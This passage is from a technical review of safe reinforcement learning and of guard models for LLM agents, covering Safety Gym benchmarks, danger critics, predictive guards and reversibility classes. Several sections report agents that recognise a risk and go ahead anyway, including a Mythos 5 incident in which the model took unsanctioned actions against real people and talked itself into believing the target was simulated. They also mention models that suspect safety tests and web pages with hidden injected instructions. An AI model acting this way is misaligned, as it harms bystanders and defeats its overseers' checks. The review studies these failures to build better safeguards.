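Suppose a fall from the bridge destroys the robot and loses 10,000. Crossing gains 0.4 over the detour, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a fall is below 1 in 25,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 75,000 crossings without a fall. If the robot has 1,000 deliveries left, always taking the detour gives up 400 in total. That is the better choice if crossing every time would carry more than about a 4 per cent chance of a fall. The designer can't find out whether the risk is that high by trying the bridge, so it is reasonable to leave a possibly false alarm in place.

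The designer can also correct over-caution later, if a simulator or an inspection provides better evidence. Wendl and colleagues similarly treat poor performance during learning as tolerable but unsafe behaviour as unacceptable.

This argument assumes that the cautious option is safe. Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, for example if the parcels contain urgent medicine or if the robot stops halfway through a task and blocks an emergency exit. In such cases, the danger model has to score waiting and turning back as actions too, and its training data has to include cases where they led to harm.

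## What Safety Gym and later benchmarks show about safety critics

Researchers often test a new method on problems they choose themselves, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Shared benchmarks test many methods on the same tasks. On the most widely used benchmarks, agents that plan ahead with learned critics do best, and agents trained with simple penalties for unsafe behavior often exceed the safety limits set for them. But the accidents in these benchmarks are frequent, mild and reversible, so the results are only weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

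### Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected researchers to move from training agents in simulators to training them in the real world, where mistakes during learning do damage. They proposed the constrained framework, with its separate cost and limit, as the standard way to state the problem. They also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring progress on it.

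Each task combines a robot, an objective and a difficulty level. Point turns and drives forwards or backwards, Car steers with two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. In Goal tasks the robot moves to a marked spot, in Button tasks it presses the correct button, and in Push tasks it moves a box to a target. A new target appears after each success until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. "PointGoal2" is the Point robot on the Goal task at the hardest level.

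The robot has to avoid dangerous patches of ground called hazards, fragile vases, pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. Each step in which it breaks a safety rule normally adds 1 to the cost.

The first baselines included CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a Lagrangian penalty on cost. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that PPO-Lagrangian kept to the cost limit better than CPO did. One likely reason is that CPO relies on approximations that sometimes produce bad updates.

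That ranking has not held in every comparison. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, gave both methods a cost limit of 25 on seven tasks, and CPO ended with the lower cost on five. The better method probably depends on the implementation, the limit and the length of training.

### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym depended on a software package that received no updates after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* and added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", tasks for several agents and tasks in which the robot sees only camera images. In the new Circle tasks, the robot earns reward by circling quickly but must not cross a boundary. In the new Velocity tasks, it earns reward for speed but must obey a speed limit. They released 16 algorithms with the suite and tested them on 54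 environments.

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) collects dozens of algorithms in one library, including RCPO, Sauté and SMBPO from earlier sections. Another suite, *GUARD* (2023), also builds on Safety Gym.

Researchers commonly set the cost limit at 25 per episode and train PPO-Lagrangian and CPO for about ten million steps. Both choices vary between papers and affect the results.

### RESPO: a safety critic that changes the agent's goal

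Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, trains a critic to estimate the probability p that the agent will ever break a safety rule from its current state. The critic learns with the same kind of Bellman equation as SQRL's, but RESPO uses the estimate in a new way. The policy minimises

(1 − p) × (λ × future cost − future reward) + p × future cost

When p is near 0, this is an ordinary Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero. When p is 1, the reward term disappears and the agent only tries to minimize cost. With λ = 10 and p = 0.9, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 1.9, so an agent that is almost certain to break a rule has little incentive to keep pursuing reward.

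Ganai and colleagues trained RESPO and its competitors for nine million steps on two Safety Gym tasks. On CarGoal, RESPO earned the most reward of the safety methods and kept violations at an acceptable level. On PointButton, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian earned less reward than RESPO on both tasks, and its violations settled at the limit it had been given. RESPO aims for zero violations, so the gap in violations between the two methods partly reflects the limit chosen for PPO-Lagrangian.

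A fairer comparison also gives PPO-Lagrangian a cost limit of zero. With that limit, it had few violations but earned almost no reward. This happens because cost can never fall below zero, so the penalty weight λ can only rise. RESPO avoids some of this because λ matters less in states where p is high.

RESPO depends heavily on how fast its critic learns. Ganai and colleagues want p to reflect the safest available policy, so the critic has to learn more slowly than the policy but faster than λ. Making the critic learn ten times faster or slower cut the reward by about half, and a hundredfold change cut it to almost nothing.

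They also tried replacing future cost with the worst single violation to come, which is what the critics in FAITH and FOCAL predict. Violations then became very frequent. Under this measure, an agent that can't avoid one bad violation gains nothing by avoiding further violations that are no worse. This weakness matters in Safety Gym because the episode continues after a violation, but it would matter much less for a catastrophe that ends the episode.

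### SB-TRPO: aiming for zero cost

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) also aims for no violations, and identifies a reason CPO becomes too cautious when given that aim. Suppose the delivery robot must drive onto the approach to collect parcels and can turn back safely from there, but still sometimes drives on towards the ledge. CPO makes whichever small change to the policy reduces cost fastest. The robot may therefore learn to avoid the approach altogether instead of learning to turn back, and then it never collects its parcels.

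SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share, normally 75 per cent, of the largest cost reduction available. The rest of the update can go towards increasing reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the exact version of this rule reaches the lowest possible cost and then the best reward at that cost.

The SB-TRPO paper compares SB-TRPO with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each method for 20 million steps with the cost limit set to zero. It reports average cost and the share of episodes with no violation, which is more informative for serious accidents. On PointGoal2, SB-TRPO completed 68 per cent of episodes without a violation and CPO completed 86 per cent. However, CPO's average reward was negative because the robot tended to move away from the goal. No method completed more than 88 per cent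 of episodes on this task without a violation.

SB-TRPO's average cost on PointGoal2 was 18, below the usual limit of 25. The agent is safe by that standard, even though it broke a rule in about a third of its episodes. In those episodes it spent an average of 56 steps in violation.

The speed-limit task for a simulated swimmer shows the problem with averages more starkly, because agents that were allowed some violations used that allowance in nearly every episode. When Wagner and colleagues raised the violation limit from zero to 15, the share of episodes without violations fell from 99 to 0.1 per cent for CPO and from 97 to 0.9 per cent for C-TRPO, a related method.

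SB-TRPO also raises doubts about how much critics contribute to these results. The main version has no critic and uses the recorded rewards and costs directly. A version with critics reached similar results once Wagner and colleagues raised the required share of cost reduction to 80 per cent. On the four tasks they compared, the two versions' shares of violation-free episodes differed by at most four percentage points. Updates took about 31 times as long with critics.

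Critics may still be useful for rare catastrophes. Each update used 20,000 steps, so at an average cost of 18 per 1,000 steps, it included about 360 violations. If violations happened once in a million steps, only about 2 per cent of updates would include one. A method without a critic would then get no information about safety from the other 98 per cent, whereas a critic could still identify states that had led to violations before. SB-TRPO's critics also only helped with training and did not block any actions.

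### SPOWL: planning with reward and cost critics

Latyshev and colleagues' agent, SPOWL, learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the result of each action. SPOWL uses this model to simulate several three-step plans and adds up each plan's predicted rewards and costs. Critics estimate the reward and cost after the third step.

SPOWL judges a plan's cost relative to its ordinary policy rather than against a fixed threshold. It keeps a plan only if the plan's predicted reward is no lower, and its predicted cost no higher, than the average for plans that policy proposes. It then takes the plan's first action only if the critics rate that action no worse than the policy's own choice on either reward or cost. This resembles the relative test in SAILR.

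Fixed thresholds worked badly in the tests. The cost critic's estimates started high because the untrained policy was unsafe, so a low threshold rejected nearly everything and the agent stopped improving. With a high threshold, violations rose steeply. When the planner ran without the critic and counted only the predicted cost of the next three steps, it often detected danger too late. That version was safe only with a very low threshold, which greatly reduced the reward. This is some of the clearest benchmark evidence that estimating danger beyond the next few steps is useful.

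Latyshev and colleagues also tested ways to combine the estimates from an ensemble of cost critics when computing training targets. The highest estimate made the agent too cautious and the lowest led to dangerous violations, so they chose the average. For training the policy, the highest estimate was often safer, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it reduced reward without improving safety.

The table compares results on PointGoal2, which both SPOWL and SB-TRPO attempted. TD-MPC2 is a planner that ignores cost, and SafeDreamer is another agent with a world model:

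| Method | Cost limit | Training steps | Reward | Cost per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | none | 5 million | 27.4 | 179 | not reported |
| SPOWL | near zero | 5 million | 13.7 | 4.8 | not reported |
| SafeDreamer | near zero | 5 million | 5.2 | 0 | not reported |
| CPO | 25 | 5 million | 3.2 | 26.1 | not reported |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 5 million | 2.0 | 33.7 | not reported |
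| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5 million | 1.8 | 35.9 | not reported |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 20 million | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| CPO | 0 | 20 million | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO | 0 | 20 million | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

Wagner and colleagues reported the 20-million-step results, and Latyshev and colleagues reported the others, so small differences between the two sets of results may reflect how each team trained and measured its agents. The gap between SPOWL and the simpler methods is too large to explain this way. SPOWL earned several times their reward at a lower cost, with a quarter of the training steps that SB-TRPO had. It earned only half as much reward as the planner that ignored safety.

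The critics are probably not the only reason for the better results. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also train cost critics, but they have no world model and can't plan. They also learn more slowly, so stopping at five million steps puts them at a disadvantage.

A tighter cost limit did not fix PPO-Lagrangian. When Latyshev and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 2, reward fell on six of the seven tasks and stayed at zero on the other. They conclude that tightening it worsened both reward and safety, but their figures only partly support this. Final cost rose on three tasks and fell on four, and the rises were smaller than the usual variation between runs. Cost during training fell on six tasks and barely changed on the seventh.

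*State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the benefit of a learned danger estimate. Its agent also has a world model, and sees only through a camera. The agent learns a score that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and training discourages the policy from letting the score drop quickly. On the six standard Safety Gym tasks, it ended with a lower cost than two other world-model agents, which only limited average cost. Its cost over the whole of training was also lower on every task except PointGoal2. The agents differed in other ways too, but they all had world models, so having one can't by itself explain the difference in cost.

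### How benchmark costs differ from catastrophes

A cost of 25 in 1,000 steps means that the robot breaks a rule on 2.5 per cent of its steps, or 250,000 times in a training run of ten million steps. A catastrophe that happened once in a million steps would appear about ten times in the same run, and learning from so few examples is a different problem.

Even the best agents commit many violations while learning. SPOWL ended with a cost of 4.8 per episode on PointGoal2, but it averaged 28 per 1,000 steps over training, or about 140,000 in total. Its critics therefore had many violations to learn from. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place where violations do no harm, and consider only the finished policy.

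OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement describes tools for agents that respect safety constraints while they train. But most later benchmark studies compare only the final policy's reward and cost, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), even though the original proposal included average cost over the whole of training. Studies by Latyshev and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues are exceptions.

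The accidents are also easy to recover from. A robot that drives into a hazard can drive out again and keep earning reward. It also learns what happens after the accident, which it could not do if the accident were fatal. A safety critic like SQRL's assumes that the first catastrophe ends the episode. OmniSafe includes versions of PPO and a related algorithm that end episodes early, which is closer to this assumption, but the comparisons described here mostly let the robot continue.

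Average cost then combines accidents that a designer would want to distinguish. An average of 25 could come from a robot that brushes a hazard 25 times in every episode, or from one that spends a quarter of the episode inside a hazard in one episode out of ten and avoids hazards in the rest. If each contact destroyed the robot, the second robot would be far safer, because it would survive nine episodes out of ten and the first would survive none.

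An agent can also have a low cost because it is idle, as with Sauté. On DoggoGoal1, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 both had a final cost of zero and a reward of zero. A table that listed only cost would make them look slightly safer than SPOWL, which earned a reward of 19 at a cost of 0.3.

### What a test of rare catastrophes would need

A more suitable test would end the episode at the first catastrophe and make catastrophes rare even for an ordinary agent. A designer could adapt Safety Gym to do this. If only 1 in 1,000 layouts contained a hazard, and an agent that ignored safety hit it half the time, the agent would fail about once in two million steps, or five times in a run of ten million. Some hazards should also come well after a point of no return, such as a slope too steep to climb back up.

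The test should give every method the same number of failures to learn from, such as 5, 20 or 100, as well as the same number of steps. Otherwise a method can do well just by causing more accidents early in training. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) partly addresses this by counting violations over the whole of training in its test domains, but it also supplies hundreds of recorded violations in advance.

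Testing would have to be much longer than usual. Wagner and colleagues average their results over the latest 50 episodes of each run, but 50 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation in up to 6 per cent of episodes. By the same bound, showing that an agent fails less than once in a million steps takes about three million steps without a failure. Comparing two agents takes longer still. An agent that normally fails ten times in ten million steps has about a 7 per cent chance of failing five times or fewer through luck, so a drop from ten failures to five would be weak evidence of improvement. Testing mainly on difficult starts, as Uesato and colleagues did, could reduce the number of steps needed.

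The results should include the share of episodes that end in catastrophe, the share in which the agent completes its task safely, and the number of failures during training. The danger model also needs its own scores, especially for how many failures it flagged while they could still be prevented and how many false alarms it raised. Reward and cost alone can't show whether an agent is safe because its danger estimates are accurate or because it avoids anything unfamiliar.

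## Using a language model's prior knowledge to estimate danger

The critics in Safety Gym learned from thousands of violations, but no company would let an agent delete hundreds of live customer databases to train a critic. A language model can estimate danger without such violations because the text it learned from includes manuals, warnings and accounts of accidents. It can flag a command that would delete a live customer database even if there is no recorded example of an agent doing so. Researchers call such an estimate *zero-shot* because the model makes it without examples from the task.

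This avoids several problems from earlier sections. The designer doesn't have to list dangers or choose a fear radius, and the estimator still rates the ledge as dangerous after the agent stops falling off it. But the model's knowledge is general, and danger often depends on local facts. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in one version and an intensive-care monitor in another. The model can't work out which computer it has from general knowledge about shutdowns.

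### Three ways to ask for an estimate

Suppose an agent is fixing a failing software test and proposes a script that deletes and recreates every table in a database. A settings file that it read earlier shows that the script will run on the production server. A designer can ask a language model about the danger in three ways:

1. **Ask directly.** The model reads the record so far and the proposed action, and answers whether the action is risky. This takes one extra call per action, but the model has to notice the settings file in what may be a very long record.
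2. **Restate the action in general terms first.** One call reduces the record to a sentence such as "an agent rebuilds a live customer database without checking for a backup", and a second call judges that sentence. The danger is now easier to see. But if the first call overlooks the settings file, the second one judges a harmless rebuild.
3. **Predict the consequences first.** The model describes what the action would do, now and later, and compares the result with a list of rules. This can reveal delayed harm, but it uses the most text, and a wrong forecast can mislead the agent.

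In each case the language model acts as a guard model, which judges a proposed tool call before the software carries it out. Developers can also train guard models on labelled steps, but the methods here mostly rely on what the model has already learned.

### Knowing about a danger and avoiding it

The agent itself is usually a language model too, so one might expect it to avoid dangers that it can describe. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this. They ran several agents on 144 tasks in which another language model simulated the tools, and collected 934 records. From these they selected 328 distinct records that contained a risky action, and turned each one into three tests:

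- The *knowledge test* describes the situation and the action in general terms and asks whether the action is risky.
- The *identification test* asks the same question about the full record.
- The *execution test* cuts the record off before the risky action and lets the agent continue. A language model scores the agent's next actions for safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

Averaged over nine models, pass rates were above 98 per cent for knowledge, 78 per cent for identification and 13 per cent for execution. The gap between identification and execution was no smaller in more capable models (its rank correlation with general ability was −0.06).

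Tang and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a prompt with safety guidelines. The second was a *risk verifier*, a separate call to the same model that criticises each proposed action and sends risky ones back for revision. An *abstractor* first restates the record in general terms, as in the second method above. The last three columns all show pass rates on the execution test:

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety prompt | With verifier and abstractor |
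|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

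Across the eight models that received both remedies, the average pass rate rose from 14 per cent to 45 per cent with the prompt and to 69 per cent with the verifier. Compared with the prompt, the verifier had little effect on how helpful the agents were. In tests on GPT-4o mini, one round of criticism gave most of the benefit, so the verifier need not add much computation. The abstractor also helped in these tests. When an agent was about to share financial data, the verifier alone flagged the range of dates, while the verifier with the abstractor flagged that the user had not agreed to share the data at all.

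Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The tests therefore measure recall but not false alarms, which matter most when danger is rare. The low execution scores overstate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Tang and colleagues chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong. A simple prompt tripled the pass rate, so part of the gap comes from agents having been told only to finish the task.

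The models are also old, but newer ones still show a gap between recognising a risk and acting safely. Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,249 situations and scored their reasoning separately from their actions. Models that recognised a risk tended to act more safely, but not always. The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases when the task could be done safely, and in 27 to 40 per cent when it could not. Removing the chance to review an action before it took effect made 52 per cent of previously safe responses unsafe.

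*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks along with 263 risky add-ons from public marketplaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 80 per cent of cases and acted unsafely in 18 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro warned in 20 per cent and acted unsafely in 53 per cent. Awareness helps, but agents repeatedly reported a risk and went ahead anyway, or warned the user only after the damage was done. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap between knowing and acting in simulated financial transactions, where models that followed the rules in conversation could break them once they had tools.

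### A model that called an action harmful and still took it

In a serious example from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

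Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. In the model's notes, they placed more and more evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the harm. With more evidence, the model more often answered that going ahead would harm a real person, but it went ahead just as often. Six of the seven models tested this way frequently took the action in situations where they called it harmful when asked.

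The model's reasoning was a poor guide to the danger. The model often concluded that the target was part of the simulation, for reasons that did not support this. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid reasons for the opposite conclusion, which suggests that the goal of completing the task influenced the model's judgement. A guard model that reads the agent's reasoning could accept the same invalid reasons.

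Asking the model a separate question is more informative, but its answer is not fully independent of its earlier work. The longer Mythos 5 had worked on the task, the more often it answered that the target was simulated. Designers should therefore probably show the guard model the original evidence, such as tool results and the user's instructions, instead of the agent's summary. The wording of the question also matters. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Some newer models also suspected that they were in a safety test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

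### SafePred: judging an action by its predicted consequences

A check of whether an action looks risky can miss harm that comes later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a Python project running and does so by changing the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project now runs, so the change looks harmless, but other services depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

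SafePred is an action filter for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It uses a language model as a world model, with no need to learn the computer's behaviour from trial and error:

1. A language model turns written safety policies into a list of rules, and adds a general rule against straying from the user's goal.
2. For each proposed action, the world model describes the next change on the screen. It also describes the longer-term effect on the task, including whether the action would create an obstacle that nobody can undo.
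3. The world model lists the rules that these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent may act. Otherwise it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

Chen and colleagues made the long-term forecast a single description instead of a chain of predicted screens, because errors build up when a model predicts many steps in a row. Errors build up in a similar way in a bootstrapped critic.

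They tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages that the agent reads. The agent was GPT-4o and the world model was Qwen3-Max. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guard that judges actions without predicting their consequences:

| | OS-Harm: kept to policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: kept to policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
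| No guard | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agents were safer and completed more of their tasks, probably because the feedback also helped them plan. There is much less evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm, which is its main purpose. Judging from the percentages, 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and the unguarded agent broke policy on only three of them. SafePred prevented all three violations. Chen and colleagues report that the agent completed 35 per cent of these tasks with SafePred, but their other figures imply 25 per cent, compared with 23 per cent without a guard.

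In a separate test on labelled steps, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe steps. If 1 step in 10,000 were dangerous, that rate would produce about 450 false alarms for each dangerous step. Smaller models without extra training more often rated reasonable exploration as high risk, the same over-caution described in earlier sections.

### Do the predictions make agents safer?

SafePred combines a forecast, a rule for blocking actions and advice to the agent, so its results don't show which part helps. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, took this kind of guard apart. They compared three ways of using predictions:

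- *No Prediction*: the agent acts without a forecast.
- *Prediction-Informed*: the agent may ask for a forecast and may ignore it.
- *Prediction-Constrained*: the guard checks each eligible action before it runs, blocks risky ones and asks for a revision, as SafePred does.

HarnessAudit, the first of their two environments, consists of digital workflows with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. Its *safety adherence* score falls as the agent breaks these limits. The other, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks, where *safe success* means that the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks. In the main comparison, the same language model supplied both the actions and the forecasts. The first two columns of results are scores out of 100:

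| Agent | Use of predictions | Workflows: safety adherence | Workflows: completion | Household: completed | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| | Informed | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| | Constrained | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2% | 20.4% |
| | Informed | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8% | 20.0% |
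| | Constrained | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7% | 28.3% |
| | Informed | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| | Constrained | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5% | 27.5% |
| | Informed | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0% | 22.0% |
| | Constrained | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0% | 26.0% |

Enforced checks raised safety adherence for all four agents on the digital workflows. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, from 64.4 to 74.5, but its completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. On the household tasks, safe success rose substantially for Gemini and fell for the other three.

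Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. Qwen's score without predictions also varied by two points between comparisons. The gains of 8 and 10 points on the workflows are less likely to be due to chance.

Optional forecasts did little for safety. On the workflows, agents asked for a forecast in 25 to 47 per cent of episodes and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action was at most 20 per cent. With enforced checks, agents used about 850,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per workflow, 6.3 times as many as an agent without predictions. On household tasks, they used 3.2 times as many.

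Zhao and colleagues next tested the forecasts themselves. They gave seven models the start of a recorded episode and asked whether a particular action, up to six records ahead, would break a rule. Accuracy often stayed fairly high because most actions are safe, but recall dropped for several models after the first action.

This test is harder than the one a danger model has to pass. If a model predicts a violation at the third action and it happens at the fourth, the test counts a false alarm and then a miss, although the prediction would have been a useful warning. The correct prediction also depends on what the agent does in the meantime, as it does for a safety critic. Weak recall on this test therefore shows that models can't reliably predict *when* a violation will happen, but it doesn't show how well they can predict *whether* one will happen soon.

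### Safety gains from corrupted predictions

The last experiment kept the enforced checks but altered the feedback. For Qwen3.5-27B on the digital workflows, the results were:

| Feedback | Safety adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
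| Real result from a test run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents do not use the predictions faithfully. The row with unrelated text supports this only in part, because the guard still blocked actions based on its original judgement. It shows that blocking alone can improve adherence and that a relevant explanation helps the agent find another way to do its task.

Reversing the guard's judgement, so that it blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky, raised the adherence score. This is probably because the agent was mostly idle, since it completed almost nothing. A gain in adherence is therefore weak evidence that a guard identifies dangerous actions, unless completion does not fall. A guard that blocks the same share of actions at random would be a useful comparison.

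In the last row, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result. Adherence was no higher than with ordinary forecasts. Better forecasts of single actions may therefore not be enough, because a series of actions can break a rule even when each action passes a check individually.

The recorded reasoning also shows agents treating a forecast of zero risk as permission to act. In one workflow, an agent about to publish something took such a forecast as confirmation and checked no further. A forecast that misses a danger can therefore do more harm than no forecast, because the agent drops whatever caution it already had.

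These results are less favourable than SafePred's, possibly in part because the agents differ. GPT-4o dates from 2024, while Zhao and colleagues used 2026 models, some of which anticipated risks in their own reasoning before any forecast. A forecast from the same model then adds less.

### Why a ranking is easier to get than a probability

Language models are good at identifying kinds of hazard from prior knowledge. Tang and colleagues' cases covered nine categories, including privacy breaches and financial loss, and the models recognised nearly all of them from a general description. Language models can probably also rank actions roughly by danger. SafePred labelled 90.6 per cent of steps correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the safe ones. If a fifth of the steps were risky, these figures imply that it caught about 71 per cent of those. None of these studies reports an AUROC, though,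 so it is uncertain how well the models rank actions.

They also don't show that a language model can give calibrated probabilities for rare events. The models in Tang and colleagues' first two tests and in Zhao and colleagues' forecasting test gave yes-or-no judgements. SafePred calculates its score from a list of broken rules, so its threshold is not a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

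Asking the model for a number would not solve this. Suppose it estimates a 1 per cent chance that the database script causes permanent loss. The true figure could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, depending on how often this company's scripts reach the production server and how good its backups are. People also write about deleted databases far more often than about scripts that ran without trouble, so the training text overrepresents disasters. A fear model trained on half-and-half batches has a similar bias, but its designer can correct for it because the mix is known, which is not the case for a language model's training text. The designer would need local records to check the language model's estimate, and the 3/n rule gives the number needed.

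A ranking is still useful for deciding what to test. A language model could replace the failure predictor in the method of Uesato and colleagues, which needs only a rough ranking of starting conditions by danger. The model's forecasts would determine which tasks to run first in an isolated copy of the company's systems. The designer would have to replace any forecast of zero risk with a small positive number, or the method would never test that task.

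## Measuring how close a software agent is to an irreversible outcome

A robot can fall off a platform only after it has driven to the ledge, so its position gives some warning, but a software agent may be able to delete a company's only customer database at any moment with one command. The danger therefore depends less on how many steps away a catastrophe is than on what the agent is about to do and whether anyone could undo it. For this reason, researchers have begun to score actions by how reversible they are.

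### Why distance gives less warning in software

Fear models rely on physical states changing gradually. Lipton and colleagues note that if every state could lead directly to every other, all states would be danger states. They rule this out for the physical world, where a car can't be parked one second and underwater the next.

An agent with permission to delete the database is one step from catastrophe throughout its task, even while it reads a help page, so the designer can't use this distance to distinguish dangerous moments from safe ones. Counting back from recorded catastrophes gives more varied numbers, but the steps before a deletion may be the same file reads and test runs that precede harmless work. Some software failures do follow recognizable warning signs, such as an agent searching for a password that it shouldn't have, and a fear radius could still help there.

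Danger depends on the action, the agent's permissions, the backups and the time left to undo a mistake. A delete command does nothing if the agent's account can only read the database. If the command does delete data, someone can restore it from a recent backup, but the loss becomes permanent if nobody notices before the backup system overwrites that copy. A danger model can account for these facts only if its input includes them.

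### Learning which changes go only one way

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) is an early attempt to measure reversibility in reinforcement learning. It defines an action's *degree of reversibility* within K steps as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state before the action within those steps. For the delivery robot, the degree is 1 for driving forward in the middle of the platform and 0 for driving off the ledge.

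Calculating this directly is hard, so they train a network on a simpler task, predicting which of two observations from the same record came first. If the robot moves back and forth between two places, the order is close to random. If one observation always comes first, the change between them is probably irreversible.

Let φ̄ be the probability that the state after an action comes before the state in which the agent took it. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

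φ̄ ≥ ½ × the probability that the current policy returns

A φ̄ of 0.05 therefore means that the agent returns at most 10 per cent of the time. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a high φ̄ does not prove that an action is reversible. This is a weakness for an action filter, which has to be right about the actions it lets through.

The estimate can also make a habit look irreversible. If an agent always runs its tests before saving its code, the order looks fixed, even though the agent could run the tests again. Random exploration reduces this problem, but slowly. If the agent takes every available action at least 1 per cent of the time, φ̄ must be below one in two million to rule out an undo that takes three steps.

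Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate both as a penalty and as a filter that rejects irreversible actions and samples new ones. In simple test problems, their policies never failed, even without the task reward. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for using a fixed time window, which can miss longer routes back, and a single threshold that needs retuning for each environment.

Software also makes irreversibility harder to measure because an agent's observations can return to normal while the effect of its action remains. If an agent sends an email and then deletes it from the "sent" folder, the mailbox looks as it did before. A network whose only input is the mailbox could learn to classify sending email as reversible.

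### Five classes of reversibility

Software tools have documentation, so a designer can often declare how to undo an action instead of learning it from experience. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1: restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
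| R2: compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without approval |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, whoever is acting already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If the agent can't edit the database, a log of old values meets only the first condition.

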